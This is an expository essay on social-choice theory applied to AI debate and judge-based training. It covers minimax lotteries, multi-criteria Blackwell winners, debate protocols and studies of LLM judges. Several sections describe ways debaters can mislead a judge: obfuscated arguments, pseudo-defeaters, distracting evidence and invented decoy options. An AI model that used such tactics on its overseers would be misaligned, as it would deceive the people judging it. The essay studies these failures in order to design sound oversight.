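Brandt, Geist and Harrenstein (2016), in *A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality*, prove that if we know only which option wins each majority vote, the uncovered options are exactly the ones we can be certain are Pareto-optimal. For any pattern of wins, there is a set of voters' rankings that produces it and makes every covered option dominated. A protocol that uses only binary verdicts therefore has to exclude some undominated options to be sure of excluding all the dominated ones.

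How much this excludes depends on the problem. In the simulations in *Majoritarian Assignment Rules*, many sets of preferences left only two uncovered assignments. At the other extreme, Miller describes Penn's result that when voters divide a dollar, every Pareto-optimal division is uncovered under McKelvey's definition. If each voter cares only about their own share, this includes giving the whole dollar to one person, so covering rules out only divisions that waste money.

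An excluded option has no influence on the lottery. Brandt lists several results of this kind: removing the excluded options or lowering their scores leaves the lottery minimax, and the judge's verdict between two excluded options never matters. The judge can therefore be very inconsistent about plans that neither proposer would name, and the lottery will not change. But raising an excluded option's score can bring it into the lottery.

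### One reversed verdict

Suppose the judge in the four-option example now prefers D to C, and every other verdict stays the same. With binary verdicts, the lottery becomes one third each on A, C and D:

| Option | Against A | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The proposers now name D a third of the time, although A is still better on every criterion and the judge still says so when comparing them directly. The judge is no longer monotone, since D beats C but A, which improves on D, loses to C. This could happen if C's proposer has a persuasive objection that applies only to A.

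Christiano's guarantee still holds because A does not reliably outperform D. If the opponent names C, D does better than A. The guarantee rules out options that lose throughout the judge's comparisons, but one mistaken verdict can be enough for the protocol to allow a dominated option.

Graded verdicts give some protection. If D beats C by only 1/3, D still loses to the original lottery on A, B and C by 1/9, because its complete defeat by A outweighs its narrow wins over B and C. D enters the lottery only if it beats C by more than 2/3. If it beats C by 1, the lottery gives A and C a probability of 3/7 each and D a probability of 1/7.

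### Duplicates and incomparable options

The exclusion proof does not apply to exact duplicates. A copy draws with the original and gets the same verdicts against everything else, so neither excludes the other. As *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* notes, the copies only split the probability the original would have had alone, which does not harm the user.

A judge who can't detect the difference between a dominated option and the one that dominates it can treat them as duplicates. In the simultaneous game, these small losses don't build up. Suppose there is a long series of plans, each slightly worse than the one before on every criterion, and the judge can't tell neighbouring plans apart but prefers any plan to one two or more steps below it. If improving a plan never makes it do worse in the judge's comparisons, the first plan excludes the third and everything after it, so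 the user gets the second plan at worst. In a knockout that breaks ties by tossing a coin, the losses can build up, because the second plan can eliminate the first, the third can eliminate the second, and so on.

A similar comparison applies to incomparable options. Let X be the Fabergé egg, X+ the egg with a dollar, and Y the wedding album. The judge prefers X+ to X but cannot compare either with Y, so a coin toss decides any round between Y and one of the others. If a knockout starts with X+ against Y and ends with X against the winner, it ends at X one time in four, when Y wins the first toss and X wins the second.

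In the simultaneous game, X+ beats X and both draw with Y, so a minimax lottery gives X probability zero. Any lottery over X+ and Y is minimax, including one that always picks the album. Thornley's policy avoids losing the dollar by keeping a record of what the judge has turned down. Simultaneous proposals need no such record, because the other proposer can always name X+.

The protocol reliably excludes dominated options only if the judge's verdicts average to a tie whenever the judge has no preference between two options. Suppose the judge has no preference between an album and an egg, with or without an added dollar, but has to pick a winner. If the judge always picks the album over the egg with a dollar, and the egg alone over the album, the three options form a cycle, because the egg with a dollar beats the egg alone. Each option then gets a probability of one third, including the egg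 alone, which is dominated. Letting the judge declare a tie avoids this, and so does tossing a new coin in every debate, but tossing a coin once for each pair and keeping the result can still produce the cycle.

### Imperfect play

Real proposers will only come close to an equilibrium, and even a small departure can allow dominated proposals surprisingly often. Suppose no option gains more than e on average against a lottery, where e would be zero in equilibrium. Suppose also that y beats x by g and does at least as well as x against every option in the lottery's support. Then x has probability at most the square root of e/g in the lottery.

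To see why, change the lottery so that it names y whenever it would have named x, and play the new lottery against the old one. The change matters with probability p(x), and the opponent names x with probability p(x), so the new lottery gains at least p(x)²·g. Since no option gains more than e, no lottery can either, and p(x)² can be at most e/g. (This bound and the examples below are short derivations, not published results.)

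| Largest gain against the lottery (e) | Limit on x if y beats it by 1 | Limit on x if y beats it by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 32% |
| 0.001 | 3.2% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 3.2% |

If C is the win rate minus the loss rate, a gain of 0.01 means winning 50.5% of debates. With binary verdicts, the sampling error is as small as that gain after about 10,000 debates. Reducing the limit from 10% to 1% means ruling out gains a hundred times smaller, which takes about 100 million debates.

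A lottery can reach the 10% limit. Suppose z beats both x and y by 0.1, and y beats x by 1. If the lottery names z 90% of the time and x 10% of the time, z gains 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 against it. y also gains 0.01, because it wins 0.1 from x but loses 0.09 to z.

The limit applies to each dominated option separately, so many of them together can make up the entire lottery. Suppose there are 100 plans, each with an improved version that beats it by 1, and the judge cannot compare any other pair. If the proposers name the 100 original plans with equal probability, each improved version beats their choice by only 0.01 on average. The proposers therefore look almost unbeatable, even though every plan they name is dominated.

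If the second proposer saw the first plan before replying, it would win every one of these debates by proposing the improved version. Simultaneous proposals remove the second proposer's unfair advantage when the judge's preferences form a cycle, but they also prevent it from responding to a specific mistake. When there are thousands of possible plans, a designer could test a trained proposer by letting an opponent reply to its proposals and checking how often the reply is better on every criterion.

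### A separate verdict on each criterion

A judge who compared A and D on each criterion separately would reveal directly that A dominates D. But the protocol would then need a way to combine several verdicts for each pair. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) proposes one that does not require fixed weights.

Bhatia and colleagues use an example with two ways of driving an automated car, one designed for comfort and the other for speed. Overall, 60% of people prefer the comfortable one, so the minimax lottery always selects it. But in the example, a majority prefers a mixture of the two to either alone. This could not happen if people judged a mixture by averaging their judgments of its parts. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that each way of driving does badly on one criterion, while the mixture is acceptable on both.

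Ideally, a lottery would win at least half its comparisons on every criterion, but such a lottery may not exist. In the four-option example, the only lottery that at least draws with A on criterion 1 is the one that always names A. The same is true of B on criterion 2 and C on criterion 3.

The designer therefore chooses a target, a set of acceptable combinations of win rates. One of Bhatia and colleagues' targets requires at least 40% on both comfort and speed, and another requires at least 30% on each and 90% in total. The Blackwell winner is the lottery whose win rates come closest to the target against the opponent that keeps them furthest away. It is named after David Blackwell, who studied games with several payoffs in 1956. With a single criterion and a target of one half, the Blackwell winner is the minimax lottery. A suitable target can reproduce any fixed weighting of the criteria,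 but some targets give results that no useful weighting can.

#### Why the minimax theorem no longer applies

Announcing a lottery first doesn't disadvantage a player that picks the right one when there is only one criterion, but it can be a serious disadvantage when there are several and the player's worst criterion determines its result.

Suppose one player in the four-option example announces a lottery with equal chances of A, B and C. The opponent names A, which is top on criterion 1. On that criterion, B and C lose to A, and A draws with itself, so the lottery wins only 1/6 of comparisons, counting a draw as half a win. No lottery can guarantee more. Any lottery's win rate against A on criterion 1 is half the probability it gives A, and the same holds for B on criterion 2 and C on criterion 3. At least one of these three probabilities is 1/3 or less.

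A player who hears the other's lottery first can copy it and win half the time on every criterion, so moving second guarantees 1/2, compared with 1/6 for moving first. The minimax theorem makes these two guarantees equal when there is only one criterion, and the earlier argument for a lottery that nothing beats depended on that equality.

If the target is one half on every criterion and only the largest shortfall counts, the equal lottery on A, B and C is the Blackwell winner, and it excludes D. A more lenient target, such as winning at least 10% on every criterion, may not exclude D. A lottery that gives A, B and C a 30% chance each and D a 10% chance wins at least 15% on every criterion, so it has no shortfall and is also a Blackwell winner. The designer can then replace D with A without lowering any win rate, but the definition of a Blackwell winner does not require this.

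#### The driving study

Bhatia and colleagues tested their idea with simulated cars on an empty road, among cones and in traffic. Fifty people compared five driving styles in pairs, saying which car was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash, and which they preferred overall. One style beat the other four overall and also won under each of nine sets of weights for the criteria.

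Two targets that favoured safe driving produced two Blackwell winners, both mixtures of the five styles. A second group of 41 people compared these mixtures with the original styles, and 27 of them (66%) preferred one mixture to the overall favourite. That mixture was mostly the runner-up (65%) and the favourite itself (31%). But 71% preferred the favourite to the other mixture, so the result depended heavily on the choice of target.

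The evidence for the successful mixture is not strong. Bhatia and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0298, but they had two mixtures that could have supported their hypothesis. Doubling the value, a standard correction for this, gives about 0.06.

The mixtures also differed from a proposer's lottery. The simulated car chose a new style at random every 18 time steps, so people watched a drive that combined several styles, whereas a proposer that picks one plan at random gives the user only that plan. People could like a blend of cautious and fast driving without wanting a random choice between a cautious drive and a fast one.

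Separate verdicts also take more work, because with several criteria the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the square of the number of options and in proportion to the number of criteria. In a longer version of the paper, Bhatia and colleagues discuss an earlier result by Dudík and colleagues that small errors in the verdicts can change the equilibrium lottery substantially but have little effect on how well it performs. With one criterion, the lottery falls short of an even win rate by at most twice the largest error in any measured win rate. Errors of up to 0.25 percentage points can therefore leave a shortfall of half a percentage point, which is e = 0.01 in the bound for imperfect play and still allows the lottery to give a heavily beaten option up to 10% probability.

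#### Training language models on several criteria

Zhang and colleagues adapted the Blackwell winner to language models in 2026. A direct approach would train an opponent to find the most damaging response on the most damaging criterion. This would take a lot of compute, and they worry that an opponent this strong could make every model look bad. Their method, PROSPER, therefore penalises the opponent for departing from a fixed reference model.

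With this penalty, a formula gives the opponent's best strategy, so nobody has to train the opponent. Its probability for each response is proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(−P/β). P is how often the trained model beats that response on the chosen criterion, and β is the weight of the penalty. Each round of training has four steps:

1. For each prompt, the current model and the reference model each write a few responses.
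2. The judge compares the responses on every item of a checklist for that prompt.
3. The algorithm finds the item on which the current model does worst, giving extra weight to reference responses that beat it.
4. Training makes responses that do well on that item more likely.

A model that fully maximised this objective would never give a dominated response if the judge were monotone on each item, whereas a Blackwell winner with a lenient target could. Suppose y is better than x on every item. If the reference model sometimes writes x, the opponent does too, so replacing x with y raises the trained model's win rate on every item. This follows from the formula and is not one of Zhang and colleagues' theorems. The incentive to replace x is weak if the reference model rarely writes it.

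Zhang and colleagues trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, using the larger Qwen3-14B as the judge. They compared PROSPER with a method that combines checklist scores using fixed weights, and with two simpler versions of PROSPER. One asked the judge for a single overall verdict, and the other used the reference model as the opponent. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, including its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general conversation.

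| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 | 71.2 |
| Fixed weights | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 | 67.8 |
| PROSPER, one overall verdict | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 | 69.9 |
| PROSPER, reference model as opponent | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 | 73.8 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 | 69.5 |

Separate criteria raised the Arena-Hard score by five points compared with a single overall verdict, but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval. With the smaller model, they raised the AlpacaEval score from 24.7 to 35.8. The full method also scored slightly lower than the starting model on IFEval, which measures how accurately a model follows checkable instructions.

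The judge used in training preferred PROSPER's responses to the starting model's about three quarters of the time and to the fixed-weight method's about two thirds of the time. These win rates mainly show that training produced responses that judge prefers. The benchmark scores are better evidence of quality because they came from a different judge, GPT-5 mini. None of these tests counts how often a model gives a dominated response, so they are better evidence that the method works in general than that it excludes such responses.

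### Lotteries that are worse than other lotteries

A lottery can be worse than another even if every option in it is undominated. We say a person prefers one lottery to another if, when one option is drawn from each, they are more likely to prefer the option from the first lottery than the option from the second. A lottery is efficient if no other lottery is better for someone on the panel and worse for nobody.

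Minimax lotteries based on graded verdicts are always efficient when the margins count judges' votes. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) explains that a judge picked at random is never more likely than not to prefer another alternative to such a lottery. If an alternative were better for some judges and worse for none, a random judge would be more likely than not to prefer it, so no such alternative exists.

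Binary verdicts do not offer this protection. In *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2018) prove that the only kinds of minimax lottery that are Pareto efficient are those based on graded majorities. They also find that these kinds are among the easiest for voters to manipulate by misreporting their preferences.

The earlier panel of five judges can illustrate the problem if we add two options, E and F. We can compare the binary lottery with an alternative that names A half the time, E and F 20% of the time each, and C 10% of the time. The last column gives the chance that a judge prefers the alternative's option minus the chance that they prefer the binary lottery's.

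| Judges | Ranking, best to worst | Advantage of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Two | A, B, E, F, C | 0.13 |
| One | E, C, A, B, F | 0.07 |
| One | F, C, A, B, E | 0.07 |
| One | E, F, B, C, A | 0.07 |

A, B and C still form a cycle. E and F each beat C by 4 to 1 but lose to A and B by 3 to 2. With binary verdicts, two narrow losses outweigh one large win, so the proposers name only A, B and C, with equal probability. Yet all five judges prefer the alternative lottery. If a randomly chosen judge decides each debate, the margins count, and the proposers name A 60% of the time and C and E 20% each. (These figures are simple calculations.)

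The same example works for a single judge with five criteria. No option the proposers name is dominated, so someone checking a single answer would find nothing wrong. But if the system answered many similar questions using the binary lottery, it would do worse on every criterion, on average, than it had to.

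## How arguments change the judge's comparisons

The earlier results assumed the judge already knew the relevant facts, so C was fixed before the proposers chose. In a real debate, C(x, y) is the outcome of an argument in which one side defends x and the other y.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show how the argument stage determines the payoffs for choosing answers. In their model, two debaters choose answers at the same time and then take turns arguing. Once the answers x and y are fixed, the argument is a zero-sum game in which each side hears everything the other says. This game has a value, which is the average reward the debater defending x gets if both argue as well as possible. Debaters who know this value for every pair of answers can treat it as the payoff for choosing that pair. If a coin decides who argues first, the value for y against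 x is minus the value for x against y. Choosing an answer is then the same game as making simultaneous proposals, with C(x, y) equal to the value for x against y.

The minimax lottery and the exclusion of covered options therefore still apply. But an option can now do well either because the judge likes it or because the case against it is hard to make in the time available.

### Arguments that remove a cycle and arguments that create one

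Suppose the judge at first prefers Bali to Alaska because it is warmer, Alaska to Hawaii for the scenery, and Hawaii to Bali because the flight is shorter. In Irving and colleagues' holiday debate, Alice objects that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. If she is right, Bali loses to both of the others and Alaska becomes a Condorcet winner, which removes the cycle. Bob then replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which restores the cycle. A missing fact removes a cycle only if it reverses one of the preferences in the cycle. In the four-option example, the judge already knows how every option ranks on every criterion, so no further fact would remove the cycle.

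A short debate can produce a cycle even when the judge's own preferences are consistent. Suppose a judge scores three plans on three criteria and would add up the scores if given enough time.

| Plan | Cost | Speed | Reliability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Q | 2 | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Now suppose each proposer can raise only one criterion, and the judge compares the plans only on the criteria raised. Each proposer picks the criterion on which its plan has the biggest lead.

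| Debate | First plan's best point | Second plan's best point | Result with one point each | Result with all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P against Q | cost, 3 | speed or reliability, 2 | P by 1 | Q by 1 |
| Q against R | speed, 3 | cost or reliability, 2 | Q by 1 | R by 1 |
| R against P | reliability, 4 | cost or speed, 1 | R by 3 | R by 2 |

With one point each, P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P. The formula for three options then gives Q a probability of 60% and P and R 20% each, so the proposers name the best plan only one time in five. If each side can raise two points, all three criteria come up, the cycle disappears, and both proposers name R. (This example is a simple calculation, not a published result.)

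The judge in the short debate is still monotone, because improving a plan on any criterion never weakens its best point or strengthens its rival's. So although the proposers may miss the best plan, they will not name a dominated one. This no longer holds when only one particular rival's proposer can use an objection, as with the objection to A that only C's proposer could use.

### Refuting a claim of dominance

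A two-move debate like the one about holidays can also test whether D is dominated. One side names an option that it says dominates D, the other names a criterion, and the judge compares the two options on that criterion alone. (This is reasoning from the two-move analysis, which Irving and colleagues do not apply to dominance themselves.)

In the four-option example, a critic of D names A, and D's defender loses whichever criterion it picks. A critic of B can name any rival, but B's defender replies with criterion 2, on which B ranks highest. Criterion 1 protects A and criterion 3 protects C in the same way. The debate identifies D as the only dominated option, even though the judge's overall preferences form a cycle, because the judge only has to make a sound comparison on the one criterion in dispute rather than overall.

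The two sides must agree on the criteria first, or the judge must be able to reject irrelevant ones. Otherwise D's defender can always find a criterion on which D wins, such as having the shortest name. The judge must also accept any claim that goes unchallenged. If a critic claims that A beats D on 40 criteria and the defender disputes one, the judge checks that one and accepts the other 39, assuming the defender would have disputed a weaker claim if there were one. Abram Demski, in the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, finds this a strange way for a person to judge. He expects people to weigh each claim on its merits, without assuming that at least one debater is honest.

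A claim about trade-offs is harder to refute. If one side says that A is better than B overall, pointing out that B is better on criterion 2 doesn't refute the claim, because the first side never denied it. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarize all the considerations and the other challenge any part of the summary. For example, the first debater might say that A is three points better on cost and one point worse on each of the other two criteria, so one point better overall. The two sides then debate whichever number the opponent disputes. Irving and colleagues think this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but are not sure that it works in general.

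Debate works less well when the judge's preferences form a stable cycle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A, because no set of overall scores can match them. The two sides could agree on another rule for combining criteria, such as counting how many each option wins. An error on one criterion could then overturn the claim that C beats A by two criteria to one, so debate could settle whether that claim is true. But debate could settle equally well that A beats B and B beats C, and the judge would still have the same cycle.

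A debater can also refute a claim that two options are incomparable. Irving and colleagues say that in the holiday debate, Bob would have to show an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets in a way the judge finds incomparable. The judge can assess this argument without ranking the destinations, but has to decide which advantages offset which.

### A judge with one belief

Kovařík and Carey also study a simple debate to learn when the truth wins. The world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for some quantity that depends on them, such as how likely a statement is to be true. Each debater answers with a number, and then they take turns revealing features, N each. They can choose which features to reveal but cannot lie about them. The judge starts with accurate expectations, updates them correctly on each feature, and ends with an estimate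 of the quantity. Each debater's reward is the distance between the opponent's answer and this estimate, minus the distance between its own answer and the estimate.

If the quantity depends on no more than N features, the debate reaches the true answer, because either debater can reveal all of them. A single extra feature can make the result as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that are difficult for debate.

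- **Unfair questions.** Suppose a statement is true only if K features all equal 1. The honest debater has to reveal all K of them, while the opponent only has to talk about something else.
- **Unstable debates.** Suppose the answer depends on whether an odd or an even number of features equal 1, and the judge expects few more of them to turn up. Each new one reverses the judge's view, and the judge is confident every time.
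- **Distracting evidence.** A debater can reveal an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The opponent then has to spend a turn revealing the solution, as Bob does when he explains about the expedited passport.

The claim that A beats D on every criterion is an unfair question in this sense. One criterion is enough to refute the claim if it is false, but an honest debater defending a true claim would need 40 turns to prove it for 40 criteria, because this judge draws no conclusion when the opponent fails to name an exception. The two-move debate is short only because its judge does conclude from that failure that the claim is true.

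Debate does better when the features are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each side presents its strongest points, the judge adds them up, and there is only one answer that both debaters give in equilibrium. The remaining error depends on how much stronger one side's unused evidence is than the other's.

Cycles cannot occur in this model because the judge has one belief about one quantity. Kovařík and Carey's proof shows that optimal answers lie in a certain interval, and that a debater's average reward is half the opponent's distance from the interval minus half its own. Every answer therefore has a score that doesn't depend on the rival, and comparisons based on such scores are transitive. Kovařík and Carey do not discuss cycles, but this follows from their formula. The scores don't depend on the rival because every debate about the question concerns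 the same number. One side wants the judge's estimate to be higher and the other wants it lower, whichever answers they gave. With plans P, Q and R, the debaters raised different criteria for each pair, so the same kind of adding up produced a cycle.

They also propose that designers could test any judge by reversing the order of the arguments. If the rewards change a lot, the debate is probably far from reliable. In their model, the side that argues second gains the full distance between the two answers, provided both answers are optimal. An inconsistent judge can still pass the test, since the one-point debates about P, Q and R give the same result in either order.

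### Objections that only seem decisive

Demski's essay starts from a judge who makes mistakes. Demski assumes that every bad proposal has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it that the judge can understand, and that bad defeaters have defeaters too. In one example, a person asks two AIs how to spend $100 they have found. The first AI suggests a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts, and the second concedes.

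The judge scores each statement as it is made. An objection that seems decisive earns 1 point, the side it defeats loses 2, and a side that concedes loses nothing. Unlike Irving and colleagues' game, this one is not zero-sum, because the scoring is meant to make an honest concession better than a false reply. Suppose that the debate ends after any statement with probability p, and that the opponent will expose a false reply if it gets the chance. If the defeated side lost only 1 point, a false reply would gain p points on average, because the debate sometimes ends before the opponent can answer. With a loss of 2 points, the average gain is 2p − 1, which is negative if p is less than one half.

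Honesty is an equilibrium in this game, but it may not be the only one. Every argument, good or bad, may have a pseudo-defeater, an objection that is wrong but convinces the judge at first. If so, a debater that doesn't trust its opponent has no reason to think honest arguments are safer than dishonest ones. After discussing the essay with a commenter, Demski accepted that if convincing dishonest replies are always available, no judge could tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. His argument therefore works only if such replies are at least harder to find during training.

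Cyclic preferences cause a different problem, because the objections can all be honest. If "you would prefer this other option" counts as a defeater, every option in the four-option example has one, so both sides can keep objecting honestly and neither has a reason to concede. The scheme assumes that some proposals survive every honest objection. As with team B in Christiano's employer example, this assumption holds for a cyclic judge if a proposal is defeated only when another option dominates it.

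### Flaws that neither side can find

Longer debates check a complicated claim by breaking it into parts. Irving and colleagues' example is counting the prime numbers below some very large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge needs only to add, subtract and test that number.

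This works only if Bob knows where the mistake is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater breaks up a claim so that only one part is false and neither side can feasibly work out which. In an example that goes back to work by Beth Barnes in 2020, Alice falsely claims that the product of two enormous primes is itself prime. She divides the possible divisors up to its square root into ranges and says that none contains a divisor. Bob can use a quick test to confirm that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor, so he cannot say which range contains one.

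Claims of dominance can have the same problem. If A and D are plans with thousands of parts, D's defender may have good reason to think A is worse somewhere but be unable to say where.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks a claim into parts, and the estimator gives a probability that each part is true. The estimator doesn't have to find the false part. The idea is that its probabilities can be nearly right even if neither side can tell the false part from the true ones. When there are q parts and the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at most 1/q². Errors this small do no harm if the overall answer doesn't depend too heavily on any one part.

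Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out two weaknesses in that protocol. It guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on what the prover does. Their own protocol covers the same class of problems and makes honesty a dominant strategy, which is the best choice whatever the other side does.

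1. Alice breaks the claim into parts and says which of them are true.
2. Bob works out how easily a few wrong answers could overturn the claim. If the claim is too sensitive to them, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, with probabilities chosen to favour the parts that matter most.
4. They repeat these steps with that part until it is simple enough for the judge to check.

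Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the assumption is not justified, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of the ones she counted as supporting it. Checking a random paper from the ones she counted would then reveal a mistake at least one time in four. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single mistake could reverse the answer, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

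Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which is 4 in the first case. A random check finds a false part with probability at least 1/ρ, so a debate with d levels catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 parts at each of three levels, a full check covers 970,299 items, but if ρ = 4, a single debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64. They also prove that no protocol that can only ask the judge questions and read the answers can do much better.

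The same measure applies to claims about the four-option example. The values of ρ in the table follow from Li and colleagues' definition by simple calculation.

| Claim | ρ | Chance that checking one criterion exposes a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| A beats D on most criteria, winning all three | 1.5 | at least 2/3 |
| C beats A on most criteria, winning two of three | 2 | at least 1/2 |
| A beats D on every criterion | 3 | at least 1/3 |

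Dominance is the most sensitive of the three claims, and its sensitivity grows with the number of criteria. A single criterion is still enough to refute it, but if only one of 1,000 criteria does so, an opponent who picks one at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing it.

Li and colleagues represent the judge as a fixed list of yes-or-no answers, so the judge must always give the same answer to the same question. This excludes a judge who wavers or whose answer depends on presentation, but it allows cyclic preferences, because the judge can always answer yes to "Is A better than B?", "Is B better than C?" and "Is C better than A?". The protocol requires a main question whose answer follows from the answers to the parts. "Is D dominated?" meets this requirement, but "Which option is best?" does not if the preferences form a cycle.

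### Rewarding the side with more evidence

Perhaps the judge can choose better by setting the right rule for who wins. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who wants to know whether raising the minimum wage has tended to help or harm productivity. Two economists with opposite views each submit four historical examples. The politician can check the examples but has no time to look for others. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, so both economists can easily find four that support their view.

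The politician can still learn which side has more evidence by announcing an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have one that fits. More generally, the politician can put every possible submission in a random order and announce that the higher-ranked one will win. If each economist submits one example, the side with 32 examples wins 80% of the time. If each submits four, that side has 35,960 possible submissions against 70, and wins 99.8% of the time.

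Heckett and Conitzer prove that this method's error rate falls in proportion to the ratio between the numbers of possible submissions on the two sides. In general, no rule can do better if neither side knows what the other could submit. If both sides do know, some rules have error rates that fall much faster. But deciding whether a perfect rule exists for a given debate is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known.

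These results assume that the judge commits to the rule beforehand and that, in each possible situation, one side is the right winner. The right winners cannot form a cycle when there are only two options, but they could when there are more, because the side with more supporting arguments wins. The judge in the four-option example chooses this way, with each criterion counting as one argument. A rule that always identified the better-supported side would therefore reproduce the cycle among A, B and C. It would also give a trivial argument the same weight as an important one.

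### Decoys and separate scores

A judge's choice can also depend on which other options are presented. A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of its rivals but not clearly worse than another. When a decoy is added, people torn between the two rivals may favour the one that is clearly better than the decoy, even though nobody would choose the decoy itself.

In a debate between two options, either side can influence the judge's comparison by mentioning a third. Suppose the judge's preferences form a cycle in which A loses to C but beats every other option. A's proposer, facing C, points out that A beats D on all three criteria, while C beats D on only two. This is true, but it gives the judge no new information about how A compares with C. If it still persuades the judge to prefer A to C, then A beats every other option and both proposers will name it. The argument has removed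 the cycle without giving the judge a good reason to choose A. C's proposer could use the same tactic by inventing a plan that is slightly worse than C on every criterion but better than A on one. A drop in the number of cycles after debate is therefore not enough to show that the arguments helped.

Scoring each option separately would prevent decoys of this kind. It would also prevent cycles, as long as the scores stay the same from one comparison to the next. But some qualities are hard to judge in isolation. Few people know whether 45 decibels is quiet for a dishwasher until they see that another model makes 55. Someone scoring separately might give a quiet machine with a scratched door a lower score than a noisy one without a scratch, yet choose the quiet machine when comparing the two.

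Tests of AI judges have found advantages in both comparing answers in pairs and scoring each one separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added distracting features to answers and found that judges changed their preference more often when comparing pairs than when scoring. When the answers were designed to be equal in quality, judges comparing pairs still tended to pick a winner, although they could have declared a tie. Proposers are trained to win comparisons, so their training rewards them for using distractions that work.

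*The Coin Flip Judge?* found a similar pattern. On a ten-point scale, the average difference between two answers' scores was only 0.19 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither model scored one set of answers significantly higher than the other. When the same models had to choose between two answers, they picked a winner, but often picked a different one when asked again.

Equal scores can hide real differences between answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 and also compared 7,000 pairs directly. In 3,662 of these pairs, the two answers had the same score although a reference measure of quality favoured one of them. GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of those comparisons, and its picks were right 78.5% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. The study attributes many of the tied scores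 to coarse scoring, not to an inability to tell the answers apart.

Pairwise comparison seems to help when one answer is better and to do harm when neither is, so harm is more likely when the proposers are closely matched. Letting the judge declare a tie may not help much, since the judges in both *Pairwise or Pointwise?* and the GPT-5 experiment could do so but seldom did.

### Questions without a consensus

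On some questions, people still disagree when they know the facts. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 such questions in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, each with two defensible answers. The questions include moral dilemmas, political controversies, unsolved scientific problems and matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where data on human answers were available, the researchers generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support.

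Radharapu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 in three roles. As answer generators, the models could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As judges, they either compared two short arguments for opposite answers or scored each one separately. In the debates, two copies of a model argued for opposite sides over three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers counted how often each model stayed neutral, which for a judge meant declaring a tie or giving equal scores.

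The models were generally most neutral when they answered questions themselves, and every model was much less neutral when comparing two arguments. Debate also reduced neutrality for almost every model on controversial questions, matters of taste, unsolved problems, moral dilemmas and questions about causes. However, both Llama models became more neutral after debates about ambiguous language, and the smaller one also did after debates about cultural norms.

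For the questions with data on human answers, Radharapu and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with how people had split. The judges that took sides most consistently matched the human answers least. A panel of people evenly divided between x and y would give C(x, y) a value near zero, while an AI judge that always takes the same side gives it 1 or −1. Proposers trained against that judge would treat an open question as settled.

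Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges tend to keep their initial stance whichever models are debating, because a judge's rate of neutral verdicts hardly changed when they swapped the debaters. But a judge could change sides on many questions and still declare the same number of ties, so this doesn't show that arguments had no effect. They also report, from reading transcripts, that judges paid more attention to how well an answer was reasoned and presented than to which side it took.

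The debates may have discouraged ties, because both debaters had to defend an assigned side and neither could argue that the question was too close to call. In Irving and colleagues' version, a debater can argue this and win. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer judges may behave differently. A tie is also not always the right verdict when people disagree. Radharapu and colleagues give the example of whether drinking alcohol is legal. Laws differ between countries, but developers may want a model to give a definite answer for each one.

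## Training proposers toward the equilibrium

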